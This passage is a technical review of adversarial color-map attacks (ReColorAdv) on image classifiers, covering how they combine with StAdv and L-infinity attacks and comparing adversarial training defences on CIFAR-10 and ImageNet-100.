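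The limit on the overlap doesn't help in judging combinations with StAdv. For ReColorAdv and StAdv, it implies that at least 1.4% of images survive both attacks when they are run separately, while 17.5% survive the combination. The results show that the combinations are strong, but not that they are stronger than running the attacks separately.

Rowe and colleagues measured the difference directly on another TRADES network for CIFAR-10, using rotations and shifts in place of StAdv. Their combined attack tried 300 rotations and shifts, kept the most damaging one and then ran a strong L-infinity attack on the result. The network's accuracy was 84.9% without an attack, 53.0% under L-infinity changes and 18.5% under rotations and shifts. Its union accuracy was 10.6%, and its accuracy under the combined attack was only 3.5%. If the two attacks had succeeded independently, the union accuracy would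 have been 11.6%, which is close to the measured value. This agreement makes the estimate of 15.6 points for color maps more plausible, although color maps may overlap with L-infinity changes more than rotations do.

### Stronger attacks at a similar LPIPS distance

A combined attack succeeds more often than a single one because it has more freedom to change the image. Raising the L-infinity bound would also increase the success rate, so combining attacks is interesting mainly if the changes are no easier to see than those from a single attack.

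Laidlaw and Feizi varied the bounds of ReColorAdv and the L-infinity attack and measured the error rate and the LPIPS distance, which uses a neural network to measure visible change. At the usual bounds, combining the attacks raised the error rate a lot but barely raised the LPIPS distance. At some bounds, it lowered the distance. For any error rate, the best combination had a lower distance than either attack alone.

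A stronger attack can change a picture less than a weaker one. These attacks tend to stop once the label changes, and a search that can use two kinds of perturbation can often change the label with less of each.

Jordan and colleagues had already found this for StAdv and L-infinity changes. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against both, with various bounds. The table gives LPIPS distances multiplied by 1,000.

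| L-infinity bound | Largest displacement | Accuracy | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | none | 36.1% | 2.83 |
| none | 1.6 pixels | 24.3% | 5.00 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 pixels | 22.8% | 2.63 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 pixels | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 pixels | 9.7% | 4.13 |

Adding displacements of up to 0.4 pixels to the L-infinity attack lowered accuracy by 13 points and reduced the distance. This combination was slightly stronger than StAdv alone, with about half the distance. However, the strongest attack, with both bounds at their maximum, had a larger distance than L-infinity changes alone.

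Their explanation is that the two kinds of change work in different parts of a picture. Moving a pixel at an edge can change its value a lot, but moving one within a flat background changes almost nothing. Additive changes work equally well in both places but are always small. Jordan and colleagues turned this into a theorem, which predates Laidlaw and Feizi's and has the same form. If a picture contains both a flat enough spot and a sharp enough edge, the combination reaches pictures that neither attack can reach alone. All 384 random CIFAR-10 pictures they checked met this condition.

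Color maps and L-infinity changes differ more in spatial scale than in location. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) compared the spatial frequencies of several attacks, meaning how quickly the change varies from pixel to pixel. Norm-bounded attacks mostly produced high frequencies, while Adversarial Color Enhancement, which passes each color channel through a curve, produced low ones. This fits the idea that color maps and pixel changes complement each other. But Xie and colleagues ran the attacks separately rather than in combination, and ReColorAdv can also produce high frequencies when the picture's own colors vary rapidly.

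The evidence on how visible combined attacks are is weaker than the evidence on their strength. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people about single attacks only, so their finding that LPIPS tracks human judgment may not hold for combinations. In Jordan and colleagues' results, however, LPIPS agrees with SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They removed the bounds and searched for the successful attack with the smallest LPIPS distance. Allowing displacements as well as additive changes cut that distance by about a third, and cut the SSIM distance by about as much, although the search wasn't designed to reduce SSIM distance.

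### Which attack should come first

For the scaling in the 2019 theorem, the order of multiplication and addition makes little difference. Multiplying first gives $cx + \delta$, and adding first gives $cx + c\delta$. With an $\epsilon_2$ of 0.1, adding first makes the additive change at most 10% larger or smaller.

For the flexible maps of ReColorAdv, the order can matter a great deal. In an RGB attack on a patch of uniform gray, applying the color map first keeps the patch uniform, and the additive change then separates its pixels by at most 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the additive change comes first, it can create two grays up to 16 steps apart, which is more than the 11 steps between grid points. The color map can then raise the lighter gray and lower the darker one, each by 0.1 of the full range. For some grays, this leaves neighboring pixels about 67 steps apart. The smoothness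 penalty discourages such a map but does not rule it out. Putting the color map first, as Laidlaw and Feizi's definition does, keeps the speckle no worse than in an ordinary L-infinity attack.

Jordan and colleagues report that the order of the layers had no significant effect on the strength of their attacks, but *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) found a clear effect. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues attacked an L-infinity-trained ImageNet network with an L-infinity change of up to 4/255 and one simple color change. The table shows the attack's success rate on images that the network had classified correctly.

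| Color change | Color first | L-infinity first |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Saturation | 52.4% | 49.1% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 50.9% |
| Contrast | 58.2% | 48.8% |

The difference probably comes from how the changes were optimized. Jordan and colleagues optimized all layers at once, so each layer could be adjusted to the others in either order. Hsiung and colleagues optimized one change, fixed it and went on to the next. An L-infinity change that comes last is optimized on the recolored picture, but one that comes first is optimized before the recoloring, which may undo part of its effect. Hsiung and colleagues also used much larger color changes than ReColorAdv, letting the hue move anywhere on the color wheel.

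Hsiung and colleagues also tried optimizing all the changes at once and found that this usually made the attack weaker. With five simple color and rotation changes plus an L-infinity change, the joint search succeeded on 72% of the pictures that a defended CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly, while the step-by-step search succeeded on about 96%. They suggest that the joint search has too many variables to optimize well. Laidlaw and Feizi's joint search had far more variables, but it also ran for 300 steps rather than ten for each change. The 22.0% and 5.7% that they report for the TRADES network may therefore be too high.

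Six changes can come in 720 orders, so Hsiung and colleagues also optimized the order by gradient descent. The same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 10.8% with a random order and 3.7% with a learned one. *CARBEN* (2022), an interactive tool built around this attack, lets users reorder the changes and see the effect on the image and the prediction. ReColorAdv, StAdv and an L-infinity attack have only six possible orders, so an evaluator can try them all. The three orders that put the L-infinity change before the color map would need a separate check for visible speckle.

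## Adversarial training against color maps alone

The most direct defence against a color-mapping attack is adversarial training with ReColorAdv in place of the usual L-infinity attack. In the two main experiments, networks trained this way classify 46% to 69% of attacked pictures correctly and lose little accuracy on clean ones, but they have almost no defence against other kinds of attack.

### The experiments

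In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi took a ResNet-32, a small 32-layer network that already classified CIFAR-10 well, and trained it for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data). Each batch of 500 pictures was half clean and half attacked. The attack changed colors in the CIELUV color space, using 100 steps per picture in training and 300 in testing.

Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with ResNet-50s, which have 23.5 million weights, compared with about half a million in a ResNet-32. They trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet-100. Their training attack took 10 steps, and their test attack took 200. As is standard in adversarial training, they computed the loss only on attacked images.

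The table compares the color-trained networks with ordinary ones. The L-infinity bound is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100.

| Network and data | Training | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | Color maps | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
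| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Color maps | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | Color maps | 90.1% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A smaller experiment had much worse results. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against color maps with a size bound of 0.04, using 10 steps. It classified 94.9% of clean images correctly, but only 21.8% under a 100-step attack with the standard bound of 0.06. The smaller training bound explains some of this, but even at that bound, accuracy fell from 86.6% under a 10-step attack to 39.1% under a 100-step attack. Dai and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the short attack, meaning it learned to resist the color maps that 10 steps can find but not the more effective ones that a longer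 search finds.

### Why clean accuracy hardly falls

On CIFAR-10, training against color maps alone lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 8.0 points for training against L-infinity attacks, 8.6 for StAdv and 9.8 for L2. On ImageNet-100, it raised clean accuracy by a point, while training against any of the other attacks lowered it by between 4.3 points (for JPEG changes) and 13.8 points (for L2).

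That gain could easily be chance. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, or 5,000 for these 100 classes. On a test set that size, a one-point difference between two networks is less than twice its standard error. The ResNet-32 lost 3.5 points in 2019, but it lost more than twice as much with L-infinity training.

The experiments don't isolate a cause for the low cost, so the explanations that follow are hypotheses.

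Color training may work partly as data augmentation. Developers routinely train on cropped or mirrored copies of pictures to teach the network to ignore differences that don't matter. Test photographs vary in lighting and white balance, so a network that has learned to ignore color shifts may classify some of them better. Learning to ignore the speckle of an L-infinity attack brings no such benefit, because test photographs don't contain it.

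A color map also leaves most shapes and textures intact, so a network can rely less on exact colors and still use those to classify pictures. Colors seem to matter little on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-32 that first converts every picture to gray gets 88.3% of clean pictures right, only 3.9 points less than the same network with color.

But color training must do more than teach a network to ignore hue. Laidlaw and Feizi also trained the grayscale version against ReColorAdv. It classified 85.8% of clean images and 38.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 88.7% and 45.8% for the color version. Pure changes of hue barely affect a grayscale image, so the attack must have fooled this network mainly by changing brightness. A defended network also has to handle uneven brightening and darkening, and discarding hue seems to make that harder.

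Alternatively, clean accuracy may stay high because the training attack is too weak. A network trained only on easy attacks can learn to resist them without losing much clean accuracy. This probably applies to the 2022 network, given how much its accuracy fell under a longer attack.

Dai and colleagues, however, then repaired most of the weakness by adding a penalty called variation regularization. For each training picture, the penalty measures how far apart the logits of two attacked versions can get, and training reduces that distance. At the strongest setting, accuracy under the 100-step attack rose from 39.1% to 72.9% at the training bound, and from 21.8% to 66.0% at the standard bound. Clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, to 94.1%, which is about as accurate as an ordinary network.

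### Why other attacks still work

The color-trained networks in the two main experiments kept at most 8.5% accuracy under an L-infinity attack and 3.6% under StAdv. Both ResNet-50s had a union accuracy of 0.0%. On CIFAR-10, the color-trained ResNet-50 kept at most 0.1% accuracy under PPGD and LPA, the two attacks with an LPIPS bound.

An attacker can get past this defence by adding an L-infinity change to the color map. When Laidlaw and Feizi did this, the ResNet-32's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 0.9%.

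The likely reason is that color training doesn't include the kinds of changes the other attacks make. In a patch of sky, a color map shifts similar blues in similar ways, so the network can still rely on tiny differences between neighboring pixels, which an L-infinity attack changes. StAdv moves edges, which a color map leaves in place.

Laidlaw and Feizi found that robustness transfers better between color maps and L-infinity changes than between either of these and StAdv. They suggest that this is because the first two change pixels in place, while StAdv moves them. This explanation fits the poor results with StAdv, but it doesn't account for the very lopsided transfer between color maps and L-infinity changes. The ResNet-32 trained against L-infinity changes kept 50.6% accuracy under ReColorAdv, whereas the one trained against color maps kept 5.7% under the L-infinity attack.

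The sizes of the two threat models could explain part of the difference. L-infinity training covers every color map that moves no RGB value by more than 8/255, while color training covers only a small part of the changes that the L-infinity bound allows. But ReColorAdv can also make larger changes. On a middle gray, the CIELUV bound allows a lightness shift of about 15 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly twice the L-infinity bound. The L-infinity network must therefore also have learned something that extends beyond its training bound.

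Color training protected the ImageNet-100 network even less than the CIFAR-10 networks, leaving it with 0.2% accuracy under an L-infinity attack at half the usual bound. Image size may be part of the reason. Larger images give an L-infinity attack more values to change, but the color map's grid stays the same size, so training against color maps would cover an even smaller share of what an L-infinity attacker can do.

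Variation regularization may improve the transfer to other attacks. Dai and colleagues measured the share of pictures that survived both the color attack at the training bound and an L-infinity attack with a bound of 4/255. The share was 5.4% without regularization and 26.8% with it. Some of the increase arises because more pictures survive the color attack. Still, at least 26.8% of pictures survive the L-infinity attack, although the network never trained on one. With StAdv in place of the L-infinity attack, the share was 0.2% even with regularization.

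Color training can also weaken protection a network already has. In a 2025 study of attacks that appear one after another, Dai and colleagues further trained a network that had some resistance to L-infinity changes, using color maps alone. Its clean accuracy rose from 88.0% to 90.4%, but its accuracy under the L-infinity attack fell from 41.6% to 29.6%.

### Conflicting results on L-infinity training

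The 2019 results gave little reason to train against color maps, because L-infinity training worked better even against ReColorAdv. The 2020 results suggest that training against color maps can be useful.

| Network and data | Color space of the attack | Trained on color maps | Trained on L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | CIELUV | 45.8% | 50.6% |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | RGB | 43.5% | 74.9% |
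| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | CIELUV | 65.0% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | CIELUV | 69.3% | 37.5% |

The RGB result has no counterpart in 2020, so only the CIELUV results conflict. On CIFAR-10, the figures for L-infinity training hardly changed between the two experiments. They also agree with a later measurement by Dai and colleagues, in which an L-infinity-trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 56.3% accuracy under a 20-step ReColorAdv. TRADES, the other common form of L-infinity training, gave 59.2% in 2019 and 60.6% in 2020. The figures for color training vary far more, from 21.8% for the 2022 network to 65.0%. The difference to explain is that color training worked much better in 2020 than in 2019.

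The attack bounds can't be the reason on CIFAR-10, because both experiments used the same ones. The length of the test attack can't be the reason either. In 2019, the L-infinity network led by 5.2 points after 100 steps and by 4.8 after 300, so a test with 200 steps would almost certainly have given the same ranking.

The length of the training attack differed more, at 100 steps in 2019 and 10 in 2020, which should favor the 2019 network. Ten steps can make a strong attack if each is long enough, and Dai and colleagues trained with steps of one eighth of the bound, over seven times as long as those of 2019, but it is hard to see why a shorter search would make the defence better. Laidlaw and colleagues tested with 200 steps, so the 65.0% isn't an artifact of a short test, unlike the 2022 network's 86.6%.

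The remaining differences are the network and the training schedule. The ResNet-50 is far larger, and Dai and colleagues cite several studies finding that robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones. It also trained for twice as many epochs, without using clean images for half of each batch. All three differences should help a network learn to resist whatever attack it trains on.

The results for other kinds of training support this reading. Between 2019 and 2020, accuracy under the attack used in training rose from 30.6% to 49.0% for L-infinity and from 26.2% to 53.9% for StAdv. The rise for color maps, from 45.8% to 65.0%, is about the same size as the one for L-infinity. It seems that the 2019 networks had not learned to resist any of the attacks very well, and that color training overtakes L-infinity training against color maps once the network learns properly. The experiments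 don't show how much of the improvement comes from the larger network, the longer training or the removal of the clean half of each batch, because all three changed at once. Training a ResNet-32 on fully attacked batches for 100 epochs would separate the effect of network size from the effects of the other two changes.

The smaller L-infinity bound probably also contributes to the large gap on ImageNet-100. It was 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 bound, while the color bound stayed at 0.06. If Laidlaw and colleagues used the same L-infinity bound in training, their network trained on changes only half as large as the CIFAR-10 network did, and less of its robustness would probably carry over to color maps.

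The color-trained ResNet-32 was trained on CIELUV maps, so the RGB attack differed partly from the one used in its training, whereas L-infinity training works directly on RGB values. A fair comparison with the L-infinity network in this test would use a network trained on RGB maps, but Laidlaw and Feizi do not report one.

ReColorAdv may also make L-infinity training look more effective than it is, because the smoothness penalty restricts the attack more against networks with small logits. If L-infinity training shrinks the logits more than color training does, the L-infinity-trained networks faced a weaker attack.

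Small gaps between single networks also warrant some caution. Dai and colleagues report two networks trained against the same L2 attack with the same stated settings. Their accuracies differ by less than half a point on clean pictures and under the L2 attack, yet one kept 44.9% accuracy under ReColorAdv and the other 33.7%. Differences of 5 or even 10 points, like those between the CIFAR-10 networks under the CIELUV attack, could therefore come from details missing from the published settings. Gaps of more than 30 points, as on ImageNet-100 and in RGB, are much less likely to.

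### Training with a larger bound

Color training can do better than the 65.0% on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with the color bound doubled to 0.12 and tested it at the usual 0.06.

| Training bound | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.12 | 92.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 8.6% | 0.3% |

The larger bound lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raised accuracy under ReColorAdv by 16.2 points. This gain makes the lead over L-infinity training, which reached 54.5%, much harder to attribute to chance. Protection against the other attacks improved only slightly.

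They tried this because a network trained with an LPIPS bound had done better under ReColorAdv than the color-trained one. They conjecture that training on a wider range of changes helps a network stay robust on images it hasn't seen, even when the test attack is of the same kind as the training attack. Doubling the StAdv bound had a similar effect, raising accuracy under StAdv from 53.9% to 76.1%, so the benefit isn't limited to color attacks. If the training attack's step size grows with its bound, the benefit could also come from the same 10 steps reaching more damaging color maps, which would make up for a search that is otherwise too short.

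Robustness falls quickly once the attack exceeds the usual bound. The perceptibility study on ImageNet-100 recorded how often each attack succeeded against a network trained against that attack. For ReColorAdv, the success rates correspond to an accuracy of 85% at a bound of 0.03, 69% at 0.06 and 29% at 0.12. An attacker who only needs the picture to remain recognizable can use a bound of 0.12, but one who wants to stay hidden can't always do so, because people noticed the changes in three quarters of the pairs at that bound.

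### Ordinary image corruptions

If color training works like data augmentation, it might also help with pictures that no attacker has touched, such as dark, foggy or badly exposed photographs. Two standard test sets for this, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, contain the usual test pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression).

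Laidlaw and colleagues tested several of their networks on CIFAR-10-C and on the ImageNet-C images from their 100 classes. They left out the color-trained networks, so the effect of color training on robustness to corruptions remains untested there. Their results show how much other kinds of adversarial training help and where there is room for improvement.

Their measure compares the rise in a network's error with the rise in AlexNet's. For a network $f$ and a corruption $c$, it is

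$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of pictures misclassified at severity $s$ and $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the share misclassified without corruption. A value of 1 means that the corruption hurts the network as much as it hurts AlexNet, and lower is better. The table gives averages for each group. PAT is training against attacks with an LPIPS bound, measured with either the network's own activations or AlexNet's.

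| Data | Training | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 1.72 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 1.87 | 1.59 |
| CIFAR-10-C | L-infinity | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10-C | L2 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10-C | PAT (own) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10-C | PAT (AlexNet) | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet-100-C | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
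| ImageNet-100-C | L-infinity | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet-100-C | L2 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet-100-C | PAT (own) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet-100-C | PAT (AlexNet) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Every kind of adversarial training in the table helps a great deal against noise, which resembles the small independent changes of an L-infinity or L2 attack. They don't help much against weather, and on ImageNet-100-C all four do worse against weather than ordinary training.

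The measure favors networks that are inaccurate on clean pictures, because it counts only the rise in error. If one network's error rises from 28% to 35% and another's from 5% to 20%, the first gets the better score, although it makes far more mistakes on corrupted pictures. This matters for the CIFAR-10 network trained with AlexNet's LPIPS distance, which misclassifies 28.4% of clean pictures, compared with 5.2% for the ordinary network. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, a 2021 paper on the same test sets, avoids the problem by reporting average accuracy instead.

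Color training might do well on the group of corruptions where the other methods struggle. Changing the brightness or contrast of a whole picture is a color map, or very close to one, and fog also lowers contrast. Neither noise nor blur is a color map, because noise gives pixels of the same color different new colors and blur mixes each pixel with its neighbors. The color-trained networks' weakness against L-infinity attacks suggests that noise would still lower their accuracy. Brightness is only one of four weather corruptions and contrast only one of four digital ones, so a test would have to report them separately to reveal the effect.

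Even a clear gain on brightness and contrast would be weak evidence of general robustness, because the network would have trained on changes much like those in the test. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* avoids this overlap by using only mirroring and cropping as augmentation. A color-trained network would also have strong competitors on the full set of corruptions. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) reports that the best pixel-norm-trained network known at the time had a mean corruption error of 12.32% on CIFAR-10-C. That network had trained with extra data against L2 changes of up to 0.5.

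## Training against color maps together with other attacks

A network trained only on color maps still fails under L-infinity changes and StAdv, so protecting against all three requires training on all three. One way is to train on a composed attack, which makes every kind of change to the same picture. A developer can also run each attack separately on the original picture, or start with one attack and add the others later by fine-tuning. Laidlaw and Feizi got poor results from composed training with ReColorAdv. Keeping the attacks separate has worked better, and in one experiment it protected against color maps about as well as training on color maps alone.

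### Training on a composed attack

Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on each combination of ReColorAdv, StAdv and the L-infinity attack. They used the same settings as for color maps alone. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under test attacks of 300 steps.

| Trained on | Clean | ReColorAdv | L-infinity | StAdv | Color and L-infinity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color maps | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
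| L-infinity | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Color and L-infinity | 88.5% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 2.7% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| Color and StAdv | 89.5% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 10.9% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| StAdv and L-infinity | 82.1% | 42.7% | 35.4% | 21.9% | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| All three | 88.9% | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 3.6% |

Against color maps combined with L-infinity changes, the network trained on this combination kept 5.2% accuracy, while the network trained on L-infinity changes alone kept 8.9%. When the test attack ran for only 100 steps, the same number as in training, the network trained on the combination did better, with 14.9% accuracy compared with 12.7%.

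The combined attack may be too strong for a ResNet-32. Laidlaw and Feizi emphasize its strength, and say that 3.6% against all three attacks is the lowest accuracy they know of after adversarial training. But they also say that combined attacks need many steps to become strong, which makes them hard to train on. If 100 steps were too few, the network may have learned to resist only the changes that a short search finds.

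The figures mostly support this second explanation. When the L-infinity test attack went from 100 steps to 300, accuracy fell from 21.4% to 7.5% for the network trained on color maps and L-infinity changes, but only from 32.2% to 30.6% for the network trained on L-infinity changes alone. Combined training also reduced clean accuracy very little. It stayed at 88.5%, almost the same as after color training, although the combined training attack was supposed to include everything an L-infinity attacker can do.

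Color maps and L-infinity changes together are a strong attack, but that doesn't fully explain why the network trained on them kept only 5.2% accuracy against them. Another ResNet-32, trained with the same settings on StAdv and L-infinity changes, kept 12.2% against the same attack, which is still poor but more than twice as high, though it had never trained on color maps.

Even the 300-step test seems too weak for these networks. The network trained on color maps and L-infinity changes kept 4.6% accuracy under all three attacks together but only 2.7% under StAdv alone. A combined attack can use only StAdv and leave the colors and pixel values unchanged, so a perfect search would lower accuracy to 2.7% or less. The gap was wider with 100 steps, where accuracy was 7.9% under the combined attack and 4.1% under StAdv. The search used in training probably missed many adversarial examples too.

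Combined training went wrong only when it included color maps. Training against StAdv and L-infinity attacks together gave 7.6% accuracy under the two attacks combined, compared with 2.7% for training against L-infinity alone and 0.1% for StAdv alone. A likely reason is that a color map has many times more values to optimize than StAdv or an L-infinity change. More attack steps, batches made up entirely of attacked images, or a larger network might have fixed the problem, but Laidlaw and Feizi don't report trying any of these.

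Hsiung and colleagues had more success with composed training, using much simpler color changes. Their defence, generalized adversarial training, combines an L-infinity change with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, each controlled by a single number per picture. The training attack also searches for the most damaging order in which to apply the changes. Since gradient descent can't choose directly between orders, the attack uses a table of weights $z_{ij}$ for putting change $j$ in position $i$, with every row and column adding up to 1. It applies a weighted mixture of all the changes at each position, updates the weights using the gradient of the loss, and then converts the table into a definite order.

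Under the full combination of changes, networks from composed training had 15% to 22% higher robust accuracy on average than networks from other kinds of adversarial training. Under the color changes and rotation without the L-infinity change, the lead was 30% to 60%. Composed training can therefore beat L-infinity training when the color search is easy. It is still unknown whether it can do so against ReColorAdv, because shifting every hue by the same amount is a far weaker attack than a flexible color map.

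### Running each attack separately

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided composed attacks in 2020. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, running each attack on the original picture. If $K$ is the set of attacks and $P(x)$ is the picture that attack $P$ produces from $x$, two of their training losses are

$$\text{average:}\quad \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{P \in K} L(\theta, P(x), y) \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\quad \max_{P \in K} L(\theta, P(x), y).$$

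A third version trains on one randomly chosen attack in each iteration. The choice of method matters when one attack is much more effective than the rest. If the four losses for a picture are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.1, the worst-case method trains only on the last attack, while the average method also trains on the three that the network already handles well.

The first row of the table gives each attack's result against a network trained only on that attack.

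| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the attack tested | 85.0–93.4% | 49.0% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 65.0% | 0.0–4.0% |
| Random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Worst case | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

Color maps were the easiest of the four attacks to combine with others in training. The average and worst-case networks did almost as well under ReColorAdv as the network trained on it alone, but against each of the other attacks, both scored at least eight points lower than the network trained only on that attack. We can't tell how much including color maps reduced accuracy against the other three attacks, because Laidlaw and colleagues don't report a network trained on just those three.

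Union accuracy can't exceed accuracy under the most effective single attack. For the average network, that attack was StAdv, at 20.3%. Worst-case training doubled accuracy under StAdv but lowered accuracy under L-infinity changes to 25.7%. Overall, it raised the lowest accuracy under any single attack by five points and union accuracy by nearly seven.

Training on L-infinity changes alone worked better than the random method, giving 54.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv and a union accuracy of 1.0%. The random method also did badly on ImageNet-100, where Laidlaw and colleagues added JPEG changes as a fifth attack. The network trained with it had 32.5% accuracy under ReColorAdv, compared with 69.3% after color training, and a union accuracy of 0.9%. On both datasets, the random method gave almost no protection against StAdv, with accuracies of 1.2% and 1.4%.

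Random selection doesn't always fail, however. When Dai and colleagues tested the same three methods on a WideResNet-28-10 in 2025, random selection reached a union accuracy of 30.8%, slightly above the average method's 30.4%. Worst-case training again came first, with 37.4%. Their test was easier in some respects, with an L2 bound of 0.5 instead of 1 and only 20 steps for StAdv and ReColorAdv. They also kept the version of each network from its best epoch, which would help if a network's robustness rises and falls as the attacks alternate. Neither paper isolates the reason for the difference.

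Random selection is attractive because it is fast. The other two methods run every attack on every picture, so their training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Dai and colleagues report 13.2 hours for random selection, 51.6 for the average and 61.1 for the worst case, counting only the time up to the best epoch. Laidlaw and colleagues considered the two slower methods infeasible on ImageNet-100. Their own defence, which takes a little longer than training against one attack, needed about five days there on four graphics processors. Training against five attacks at once would probably have taken at least two weeks.

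### Adding attacks one at a time

These methods assume that the developer knows every attack before training starts, but researchers keep publishing new ones. Dai and colleagues therefore studied the case of a developer who deploys a network trained against L2 changes and then learns of StAdv, L-infinity changes and ReColorAdv, in that order. The developer first trains for 100 epochs, then fine-tunes for 10 more after each discovery. The table shows the results when each round of fine-tuning uses only the newest attack.

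| Latest training | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L-infinity | ReColorAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.2% | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| StAdv | 80.9% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| L-infinity | 88.0% | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

Machine learning researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. The StAdv round raised accuracy under StAdv to 54.5%, but the L-infinity round removed most of the gain. The trade-off was especially poor for fine-tuning on color maps, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points under ReColorAdv, where the network was already fairly strong, but lowered it by 12.0 points under L-infinity changes and 7.2 under StAdv.

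One remedy is to replay the old attacks during fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues use a rule that Croce and Hein devised for pixel norms, which draws one attack for each batch with probability

$$p(P) = \frac{\text{err}(P)}{\sum_{Q \in K} \text{err}(Q)},$$

where $\text{err}(P)$ is a running average of the network's loss under attack $P$. Attacks that still succeed often therefore get more of the training. If we use the final network's test errors as a rough guide, about 35% of the batches would go to L-infinity changes, 30% to StAdv and only 17% each to L2 changes and color maps.

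Their other remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits. If $h(x)$ is the list of logits for picture $x$ and $C(x)$ is the set of images that the attack can produce from it, the largest logit movement for that picture is

$$d(x) = \max_{\tilde x \in C(x)} \|h(\tilde x) - h(x)\|_2.$$

The training loss includes an added penalty, $\lambda$ times the average of $d(x)$ over the training images. TRADES has a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of logits. A full search for the maximum would be slow, so the search takes a single step.

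They justify the penalty with a theorem about the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. Let $L_1$ be the larger loss, $L_2$ the smaller, and $\bar d_1$ and $\bar d_2$ the average largest logit movements under the two attacks. If the loss changes by at most $M$ times the movement of the logits, then with high probability

$$L_1 - L_2 \;\le\; M(\bar d_1 + \bar d_2) + D,$$

where $D$ allows for sampling error. Dai and colleagues conclude that penalizing movement under one attack should also help against another.

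The theorem supports this less than it appears to. An attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so $L_2$ is at least as large as the loss on clean pictures. The gap is therefore at most the difference between $L_1$ and the clean loss, which is at most $M\bar d_1$ plus sampling error. This bound doesn't need the $\bar d_2$ term, so only movement under the more damaging attack matters. If L-infinity changes are more damaging than color maps, a penalty on color maps guarantees nothing about them.

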